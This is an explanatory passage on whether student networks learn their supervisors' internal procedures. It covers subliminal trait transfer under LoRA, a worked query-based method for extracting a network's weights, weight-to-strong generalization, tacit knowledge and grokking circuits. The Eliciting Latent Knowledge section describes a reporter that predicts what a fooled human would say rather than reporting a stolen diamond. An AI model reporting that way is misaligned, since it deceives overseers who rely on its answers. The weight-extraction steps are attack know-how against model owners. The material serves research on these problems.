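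- When they set the student's activity along its new direction back to what it would have been before training, more than half of the trait disappeared.
- When they added the student's direction to an untrained model, that model began to show the trait.

So the student had inherited part of the internal cause of the teacher's preference, but only a coarse part. A steering vector shifts the model's activity in one fixed direction, and the experiments don't trace how that shift leads to the word "cat". Other causes may also account for about half of the student's trait.

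The vectors helped predict which traits a student could acquire. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. The vectors may also explain why transfer between different models usually fails. Adding OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait, as one would expect if the two models represent the trait differently.

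Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed a simpler mechanism. A model may be unable to make "owl" more probable without also making some unrelated number, such as "087", more probable. Thirty thousand examples could then reveal the teacher's probabilities, just as many hard labels sampled for one photo would reveal its soft label. But Blank and colleagues cite later work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect persists without such linked numbers. Schrodi's team traced it to a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this explanation, because filtering out those positions usually reduced the effect more than other methods did. However, a developer needs to compare teachers with different preferences to find those positions.

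### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning in language models also depends on training details unrelated to the trait being passed on, such as a preference for owls. Most of the open experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each table of weights, built from two much thinner tables. The rank is the width of the thin tables. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

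In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate values. Without training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. Students of a teacher that favored wolves did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only with LoRA.

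The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One group of students trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". They named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. These students had learned a response triggered by the familiar prompt rather than a general preference for wolves.

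Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This fits the open language models they tested, but it doesn't explain subliminal learning in the digit networks, which have no LoRA corrections. It is unclear whether the conclusion applies to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Other results suggest that the effect takes more than one form. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which suggests that accidental details of the weights matter. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived a faithful paraphrase of the teacher's text, and *Verbalizing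 Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher answered a wide range of questions. Ordinary text gives a teacher many more ways to express a preference than numbers do, so some of these students may have learned from the meaning of the text.

### Recovering the weights

A student trained by gradient descent rarely becomes an exact copy, but a researcher who chooses the queries can sometimes calculate a small network's weights directly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a codebreaking problem in which an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Like Angluin's algorithm for state machines, the method depends on choosing informative queries.

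It works on networks whose units output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network changes in straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and computes

3 × max(0, x + 2y − 4)

An attacker who sees only the outputs can proceed like this:

1. Keep y at 0 and raise x. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 4 and then rises by 3 for each unit of x. The bend shows where the hidden unit switches on.
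2. Just past the bend, raise y instead. The output rises by 6 for each unit of y, twice as fast as for x, so the weight on y must be twice the weight on x.
3. Combine the two results. The unit switches on where x + 2y = 4.

An attacker can't tell from the outputs whether the network multiplies by 3 at the end or has weights of 3 and 6 and a threshold of 12 from the start, because both versions give the same output for every input. The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect the output either. Researchers therefore say that they recover the weights "up to symmetries". In a deeper network, the attacker can recover the first layer, calculate its outputs and then attack the next layer in a similar way.

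The basic method assumes that the network's units produce sharp bends and that the attacker knows the network's layout, can submit any input and receives very precise outputs. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement to know the layout. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues have presented a method for networks that return only hard labels. They describe its running time as polynomial, but Ito, Miura and Todo have questioned that description.

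If the attack succeeds, the imitator has the teacher's procedure as well as its function, apart from harmless differences in scale and order. The answers to well-chosen questions can therefore be enough to determine a procedure, but only when the attacker knows in advance what kind of procedure to look for. Without that knowledge, the attacker couldn't rule out a lookup table that gives the same answers.

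### Telling the truth or predicting the supervisor

A perfect copy of a supervisor also makes the supervisor's mistakes. This becomes a problem when people train a model that has information they lack. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show, and its internal activity may represent what is really happening in the vault. People want to add a component, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" using cases where they are confident of the answer.

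At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the system's internal activity represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would say. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there.

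Like the imitators that read A and B, the two reporters differ only on cases absent from training. The usual remedy is to test them on cases where they disagree, but here people would label those cases wrongly. If people include the photograph trick in the training data and mistakenly label it "yes", training will favour the simulator.

People could still stage some thefts and label them correctly. That would expose a reporter that predicts what a fooled viewer would say, but not one that predicts what the people who staged the theft would say, because they know the truth. The second reporter would differ from a truthful one only when nobody involved understands the trick.

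Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to make training favour the translator, and look for a case where each would fail. One way is to penalise reporters that do a lot of computation. The system has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so a translator could reuse this work, while a simulator would have to model a person's reasoning. However, the system might represent the world so differently from humans that translating its representation takes more computation than predicting a person's answer.

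### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the problem of a fallible supervisor into an experiment by using a small language model in place of the human. They first trained the small model on correct labels, and then had it label new examples, with some mistakes. A much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure was

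performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the three terms are accuracies and the ceiling is that of the larger model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover nothing.

The students usually did better than their supervisors, although nothing in the labels showed which ones were wrong. The gains were clearer on text classification than on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also got better results on the text tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. The likely explanation is that a large model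 already represents distinctions such as whether a review is favourable, and can learn to use these more easily than it can learn the supervisor's particular pattern of mistakes.

When the supervisor is right, a student that learned the task and one that learned to predict the supervisor would give the same answer, so cases where the supervisor is wrong are more informative. Suppose a student gives the supervisor's wrong answer in 55% of those cases. Some of them may simply be hard, so the copy of the larger model that was trained on correct labels provides a baseline. If that copy makes the same mistakes in 40% of the cases, only the other 15 percentage points suggest that the student is imitating the supervisor.

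If a supervisor labels every review that mentions a refund as negative, and the student does the same with new reviews, the difficulty of the reviews is a poor explanation for their shared mistakes. The student has learned something about this supervisor, but it may have learned only the shortcut, not a separate model of the supervisor that it uses to produce its answers. An intervention could help distinguish these possibilities, for example by changing an internal estimate of the supervisor's answer and checking whether the student's own answer changes too.

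Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that connects a student's improvement to its failure to copy. With errors measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student differs from it by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof treats functions as points in space. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's among those the student can learn. Suppose the functions the student can learn include the correct one and every blend of any two of them. Then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the correct function would bring it closer to the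 supervisor, so it wouldn't have been the closest point. The limit on the student's error then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

The guarantee depends on the student being unable to represent the supervisor's mistakes. If it can represent them all, the closest function is the supervisor's own, the disagreement is zero, and the student has the same error as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their experiments. Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much more easily than those of a small model. Students with human supervisors could therefore copy more errors than the students in the experiments did.

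## Knowledge defined by internal causes

A system can give the right answer in every case even if nothing inside it corresponds to the rule behind the answers. So under one definition of knowledge, a system knows a rule if all the answers the rule covers have a common internal cause that matches the rule. Philosophers developed this definition for people, who follow rules of grammar and meaning that most of them couldn't state. Philosophers call whatever guides these speakers tacit knowledge.

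### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981, Gareth Evans described an imaginary language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a refers to John and b to Harry. F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so "Fa" means that John is bald.

Suppose a teacher trains two people, Ann and Ben, to give the meaning of every sentence. Ann memorises 100 separate entries, one for each sentence. Ben has an entry for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them: a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to. Once both have learned the language, they give the same answers. But they would learn, forget and correct it differently:

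| | Ann (100 entries) | Ben (20 words and a rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the 19 sentences about John or baldness | understands 19 sentences | understands all 100 |
| Loses one word or sentence entry | loses 1 sentence | loses 10 |
| Corrects one word or sentence entry | changes 1 sentence | changes 10 |

The first row has 19 sentences because "Fa" is about both John and baldness. Together, those sentences contain every word. Ben can compare "Fa" with "Fb" to find out what b refers to, and go on to work out the other 81 sentences. Somebody would have to teach Ann each of those 81 separately.

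Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's account of the difference. Ben has 20 internal states, one for each word. His response to any sentence is caused partly by two of them, and each contributes to his responses to ten sentences. Ann has 100 states, each of which helps to cause her response to a single sentence. Evans thought that a good theory of the brain would settle which description fits a speaker, and that patterns of learning and loss would be strong evidence in the meantime. Wright gives these patterns more weight, because they would determine which theory of the brain we accepted. A network raises the same problem, because its internal activity is a long list of numbers and researchers have to find out which of them together form one state.

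Evans counts 20 states, although Ben's theory has 21 parts if we include the rule of combination. A third speaker, Cara, might have no separate rule, but ten predicate entries that each include instructions for combining with a name. She could learn and forget words in the same patterns as Ben. The philosopher Martin Davies used revision to tell such speakers apart, as the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains. If everyone began to use "Fa" to deny that John is bald, and changed the other sentences in the same way, Ben would have to revise one rule and Cara ten entries.

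Davies also had to revise his account to handle a case he described in 1987. A speaker has Ann's list of 100 meanings, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need nutrients to keep their contents. The nutrients flow along paths arranged so that one failure wipes out every sentence with a particular word. This speaker can lose all ten sentences about John at once, just as Ben would if he forgot *a*. But the nutrients affect only whether a cell keeps its contents, so if the speaker finds out that *a* refers to Jack and not John, she still has to correct ten cells. Davies therefore required the common cause to be sensitive to the information, so that revising it in one place changes all the answers that depend on it.

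The blog post suggests that someone could probably invent a similar counterexample for revision. Suppose the cells were wired so that correcting one sentence about John automatically corrected the other nine. This is less clearly a counterexample, because a mechanism that finds every sentence containing *a* and changes each correctly already does much of what Ben's entry for *a* does.

### Whether a shared cause is knowledge

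Evans did not think that Ben believes the contents of his entries in the ordinary sense. Wright illustrates why with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it too, but she might also keep it away from her family, or take small doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the food, so saying it has a belief adds nothing to saying it has learned to avoid the food. Ben's entry for *a* is similarly limited, because he uses it only to understand sentences.

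The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises the related doubt that the rules of a language may merely describe its speakers. Equations in physics describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but she needn't know them to keep her balance. Evans's definition at least separates the two cases, because the equations describe the cyclist's movements whatever is happening in her brain, while the claim that Ben has an entry for *a* could turn out to be false. The blog post still concludes that tacit knowledge isn't a form of knowledge, because it has no connection to reasons or justification, and the speaker may not even have the concepts a theorist uses to describe it.

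Wright objects that we could describe Ben with Ann's list of 100 meanings and add a hypothesis about causes, such as "one brain state is involved in every sentence that contains a". We would not then have to describe that state as information about John. This is a good objection to treating the state as a piece of meaning, but it matters less for comparing an imitator with its supervisor, because Wright's alternative also distinguishes Ann from Ben. On either description, we can predict from a shared cause which answers will change together.

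### Davies's grades and conditions

Davies applied the idea to neural networks in 1990. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes the three grades of knowledge that he distinguished:

- *Mere conformity.* The system's answers match the rule, though they may match other rules equally well. Ann conforms to Ben's rule, and so would a lookup machine.
- *Tacit knowledge.* The rule isn't written down in the system, but it describes an internal cause of the answers.
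- *Explicit representation.* The system stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed, as MYCIN does.

The grades describe how a system holds a rule, not whether the supervisor uses the same rule. MYCIN explicitly represents the rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but the physician may be working from the reason for that rule. If so, an imitator that knew the reason only tacitly would work more like the physician than MYCIN does.

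Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs represent something. Here, they are about buildings and cities.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Cases that share a pattern also share a cause. One mechanism produces all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces all those about the Brandenburg Gate.
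3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs of one kind share a physical property that engages the right mechanism. For example, the same pattern of activity might occur whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

The definition depends mostly on the second condition, which interventions can test. If one mechanism produces all of a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change all of those answers and leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate the same. In a network that had memorised each sentence separately, the same kind of change would affect only one sentence.

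### Davies's doubt about networks

Davies thought typical neural networks fail the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both. A rule about coffee might then describe the network's answers but not what causes them.

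*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses a similar view, which it credits to Paul Smolensky. On this view, a set of rules describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but that behaviour isn't caused by knowledge of those rules.

By this reasoning, a network that treats similar inputs in similar ways gets the same grade as a lookup table, which seems too harsh. Two patterns can also differ in most respects and still share the property that matters. A threshold unit, for example, responds the same way to every pattern that pushes its total input past the threshold. Likewise, the taxi network's activity varied between visits to the same intersection, but the network still used a common pattern to choose the next turn.

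Budding replies to Davies by weakening his third condition. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She argues that this similarity is enough, because it lets the model recognise related inputs and process them in similar ways.

Closeness can't be enough, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier also treats nearby inputs alike, and "Paris" and "Rome" have similar meanings but need different answers to a question about the Eiffel Tower. A language model also has a property closer to Davies's original one than Budding's reply suggests. The model usually starts with the same embedding for a word wherever it appears, and later layers mix in the context. Sentences that contain "coffee" therefore share an exact property at the start. The weaker condition is still useful for paraphrases that refer to coffee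 without using the word. In either case, researchers have to show that the similar inputs actually share a cause.

### Editing a stored fact

Budding's evidence for a shared cause comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They first looked for the part of a language model that supplied a fact. They disrupted the model's activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. The most important pieces were in the middle layers. They suggested that parts of these layers store pairs, each with a key that identifies a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a value that describes it.

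They then changed the weights to replace one value. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model also gave the new location when the question was reworded, and it described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same.

This looks like Ben correcting one entry, and Budding treats it as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. She acknowledges that some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected other facts. Davies's definition doesn't specify how many exceptions to allow. A network with a few exceptions is much more like Ben than Ann, so it seems reasonable to treat systematicity as a matter of degree.

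However, a successful edit needn't show where the model stored the original fact. Budding cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that edits worked about as well in other places as in those Meng's method had identified. An edit might change the model's answer at any layer the information passes through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread across several layers, in which case the search would have found only part of its cause.

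The edits are perhaps better evidence for Davies's third condition than for his second. An edit attaches a new value to a particular key, so it can affect a paraphrase only if the paraphrase produces a similar key. The results therefore suggest that different sentences about the Eiffel Tower have a common property at that point in the network. They are weaker evidence that a single mechanism caused all the original answers. The restoration experiments test this more directly, but Hase's results make it harder to know what those experiments locate.

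### Adding numbers on a circle

Arithmetic allows a closer check, because the supervisor's rule is simple and the network can be small. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the rest correctly.

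The researchers worked out how it did this. The procedure resembles adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that 113 steps make a full turn and 113 lands on the same point as 0. The network uses several such circles. On circle k, each step covers an angle of

w = 2πk / 113

so a larger k means going round the circle more times before returning to the start. For each circle, the network does the following:

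1. It looks up the coordinates of both numbers, a and b. These are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
2. It combines them to find the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

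The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when c is at the same point on the circle as a + b. The network adds the scores from all the circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

One circle would be enough in principle but would leave little room for error. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest-scoring answers, which are 16 away from it, score about 2.6.

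The researchers found these circles in the network's weights and activity, then tested their account with interventions. The two coordinates on each of the five circles give ten values, each corresponding to a direction in the activity of the network's 512 hidden units. The table shows how several changes affected the loss. For comparison, giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

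| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activity of 433 hidden units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five circles' contribution to the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else made it do slightly better than before. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores also increased the loss considerably, while removing other frequencies did no harm. This is strong evidence that the circles cause the answers. The small improvements show that the formulas don't describe the network exactly, because an exact description would include its errors. They describe a slightly more accurate version of it, much as Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules were sometimes more accurate than the networks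 they came from.

### Applying the definition

The addition network meets Davies's conditions unusually well. Its inputs and outputs represent numbers. The 113 pairs whose answer is 37 lead to roughly the same ten values, and the same mechanism handles every pair. The network also looks up the same list of values whenever it receives the number 50 and adds another list for the number's position. It therefore satisfies even the original version of the third condition, which Davies thought networks couldn't meet.

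So the network tacitly knows a rule for adding modulo 113, but its rule differs from the usual procedure. A person or an ordinary program would add the numbers, carrying digits where necessary, and subtract 113 if the total were 113 or more. The circle procedure doesn't need the subtraction step, because 150 and 37 are the same point on every circle. The network received each number as a single arbitrary symbol, so it couldn't have learned to carry digits from its inputs alone, and it had to learn even the order of the numbers from the supervisor's answers.

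The network also resembled Ann before it resembled Ben. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, its accuracy on new pairs stayed low, but the circles were already developing. The researchers detected this by removing the five circles from the network's scores, which did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples as training continued. Those answers had therefore begun to depend on the circles. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

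For thousands of passes, the network contained a partly formed rule that barely showed in its answers to new pairs, somewhat like the chess network's overridden solutions. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes a "rogue" alternative to Smolensky's view that fits this stage fairly well. A rogue model has two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them really has the knowledge that the rules describe.

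Weight decay, a part of training that keeps weights small, made the memorised answers fade, because the circles need less total weight than a memorised list. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never learned to handle new pairs. The supervisor's answers were the same with or without this pressure, so they did not determine whether the network learned a list or a rule.

### A second way to add

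The supervisor's answers also don't determine which rule a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the Clock, Zhong and colleagues' name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. Others used a different procedure, the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it finds the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. With w now equal to 2πk/59, the midpoint's coordinates are

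cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets gives a direction from the centre that depends only on the sum. The factor in front of it gives the distance from the centre, and when it is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices a topping is on.

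It can do this with absolute values, which make opposite sides count as the same. A unit that outputs its total if positive and zero otherwise can produce an absolute value with the help of a second unit that does the same for the negative of the total. The network also needs to double the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b), and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t provides a way. The final score for an answer c is roughly

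|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first makes the Pizza's answer less certain when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Midpoints on one circle therefore don't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, because pairs that are opposite on one are usually closer together on another. Using only its main circle, one Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly.

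Zhong and colleagues compared a typical network of each type. Both gave the right answer to every pair, but their scores and their responses to small changes were different:

| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Same small change to a or b has the same effect (1 = always) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Score of the right answer is independent of a − b (1 = completely) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The first row measures how similarly a score responds to changes in the coordinates of a and b. The Pizza network averages the two sets of coordinates, so changing either has the same effect, whereas the Clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing a depends on b. The second row reflects the Pizza's extra factor. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

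Soft outputs have an advantage over hard labels here, because the networks' scores could distinguish at least these two candidates, while their chosen answers alone couldn't. A researcher still has to know what kind of difference to look for, and the Pizza was unknown until someone examined a network that didn't fit the Clock.

The procedure a network learned depended partly on its design. The Clock requires multiplying values, which attention makes easier. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may have used both procedures, on different circles.

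Many networks used neither in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these cases. This makes it risky to generalise from the first network researchers manage to understand.

The Clock and the Pizza may also be two versions of one procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, you can identify any number from 0 to 14 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. If those remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. In the networks, each circle similarly gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer scores highly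 on all the circles. In one Pizza network, a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

At this coarser level of detail, a Clock network and a Pizza network could count as knowing the same rule. But a description can be so coarse that it leaves out the procedure. "Adds modulo 59" fits both networks and the supervisor, but it specifies only the function they compute. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is more informative because it predicts that removing one circle will make the network confuse particular groups of answers.

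### Explanations that fit too easily

The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how we could know which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. Interventions can distinguish the rules for Ann and Ben, but may not rule out every other explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that several explanations can fit a single network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any algorithm will fit if the mapping between its steps and the network's activity is flexible enough.

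The addition network illustrates how such a mapping works. Suppose a researcher claims that it adds by carrying digits. In column addition, the units of 47 + 38 add up to 15, which leaves 5 in the units column and carries 1 to the tens, giving 85. With the carry forced to 0, the answer would be 75. To test the claim, the researcher has to make the same change inside the network. She takes the activity that the network produces for 40 + 35 and labels it "47 + 38 with the carry removed". When she inserts this activity, the network answers 75, as her claim predicts.

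The researcher could make a similar entry for every pair and every change to the carry, and her claim would pass all the tests even though the network doesn't carry digits. She did the column addition herself when she chose the labels, and the network only had to give correct answers to ordinary sums. An intervention can therefore confirm a false account if the researcher can decide afterwards what each pattern of activity means.

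One remedy is to fix the mapping using some inputs and test it on others. A plain list of labels would then fail, because it doesn't cover any new patterns of activity. But a powerful mapping could still pass by reading a and b from the network's activity and computing the carry itself. Researchers also need to keep the mapping simple, so that the network does most of the computation. The account of Nanda and colleagues does well by this standard. It uses ten fixed directions, which have the same meaning for every pair of numbers, and their coordinates follow from a short formula. By contrast, the researcher with the carry needs a separate label for each case.

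Simple mappings rule out some explanations but can leave more than one. They don't determine whether a network should be described as using the Pizza algorithm or an approximate remainder theorem, since these are compatible descriptions at different levels of detail. This is less of a problem than the false carry, because both descriptions correctly predict the effects of interventions. Two explanations can also differ only in how much of the network they include. In one Pizza network, three circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy. Three more, which reached only 16.7% on their own, raised it to 100%. An explanation needs the extra circles only if it is meant to account for every answer rather than nearly all of them.

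A simple mapping can also miss a real rule, because what looks simple depends on how the researcher describes the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for the circles that explain addition and found that multiplication seemed to need all the frequencies, which suggested a very different procedure that was harder to understand. The paper finds that only a few frequencies matter when the numbers are reordered.

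The new order uses powers. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The multiplication network similarly places each number on its circles according to which power it is, then adds as the Clock does.

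Researchers who knew only the first analysis might have concluded that the network had no simple rule for multiplication. It had one, but the rule was hard to see in the order that suits addition, just as the doctor's three reasons for a scan were hard to see in the eight-clause form. Failing to find a common cause is therefore weak evidence that a network merely conforms to a rule, especially if researchers have tried only one way of describing its activity.

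## Knowledge defined by answers, information and use

Some definitions of knowledge rely on a system's behaviour, the information it contains or the way it ranks possible answers, and don't require researchers to find a shared internal cause. However, these definitions were mostly meant for knowledge of facts about the world. A network trained on a chess engine's moves may know that a rook sacrifice wins without knowing how the engine found it, so a test for knowledge of chess may have to change before it can detect knowledge of how the engine works.

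### Knowledge that predicts behaviour

Engineers describe a computer at several levels. Voltages in the circuits represent bits, and the bits represent the symbols that a program works with. A programmer can understand the program without knowing about the circuits. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed another level above the program, at which an agent is described only by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. The agent follows the principle of rationality, which says that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that this principle predicts what it does.

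Suppose a customer at a café that gives away every third coffee always buys two small coffees and then asks for a large one. An observer can predict this by assuming that she wants to save money and knows about the offer. The prediction works whether she counts in her head or checks her receipts.

Newell deliberately ignores such differences. In his account, knowledge concerns the agent's environment, not its internal processing, so Ann and Ben have the same knowledge of their hundred sentences. He also argues that no stored structure can be the knowledge itself. A chess player can answer endless questions about a position, such as whether the queen could take a pawn if a bishop moved, but works out the answers only when they matter.

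On this definition, anyone who knows the rules of chess would also know everything that follows from them, including the best move in every position. Newell replies that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but poorly for predicting what someone will work out from unfamiliar axioms in a short time.

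Sometimes a description of what an agent knows and wants doesn't predict what it will do. Newell's example is a Frank Stockton story in which a princess sees her lover forced to choose between two doors. She knows that one hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry, and she signals to him which to open. Her goals conflict, so even a complete list of what she knows and wants doesn't reveal which door she chose.

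Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses Newell's idea to distinguish programs that gain knowledge from those that only become more efficient. A program learns at the knowledge level if its description at that level changes over time. Combined with Newell's broad notion of knowledge, this definition oddly implies that training the chess engine Leela's network on the results of its own search would add no knowledge and only save time, because the engine already contains the rules of chess. The network that learned to make legal moves from Stockfish's choices did gain knowledge, because nobody had given it the rules.

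An observer can often attribute more than one goal to an imitator. Suppose a network copies a doctor who overlooks one kind of tumour. The observer could say that the network aims to find tumours but doesn't know about that kind, or that it aims to give the doctor's answers and knows the doctor well. Both descriptions predict the same answers.

Newell's principle suggests a way to tell them apart, because an agent can use the same knowledge for different goals. Someone who knew about the doctor's blind spot could use that knowledge to decide which scans need a second opinion. Researchers could train the network on a few examples of this new task and check whether it learns faster than a similar network that copied a different doctor. To test whether a network knows how Stockfish decides, they could ask it which of Stockfish's moves would change with less search time. Knowing good moves might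 help a little, but knowing how the search proceeds would help much more.

The definition may not apply to a plain classifier. Newell himself finds it unclear in what sense a system can have knowledge if an observer can't treat it as rational.

### The go-kart that records everything

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, looks for a definition of knowledge in terms of physics. The post is part of a series about how to test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in some region of a physical system. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

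I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a go-kart is approaching a bend that is equally likely to go left or right. The uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the go-kart has a sensor that gives the right direction 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

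The sensor therefore has about 0.53 bits of information about the bend. A perfect sensor would have 1 bit, and one that was right half the time would have none.

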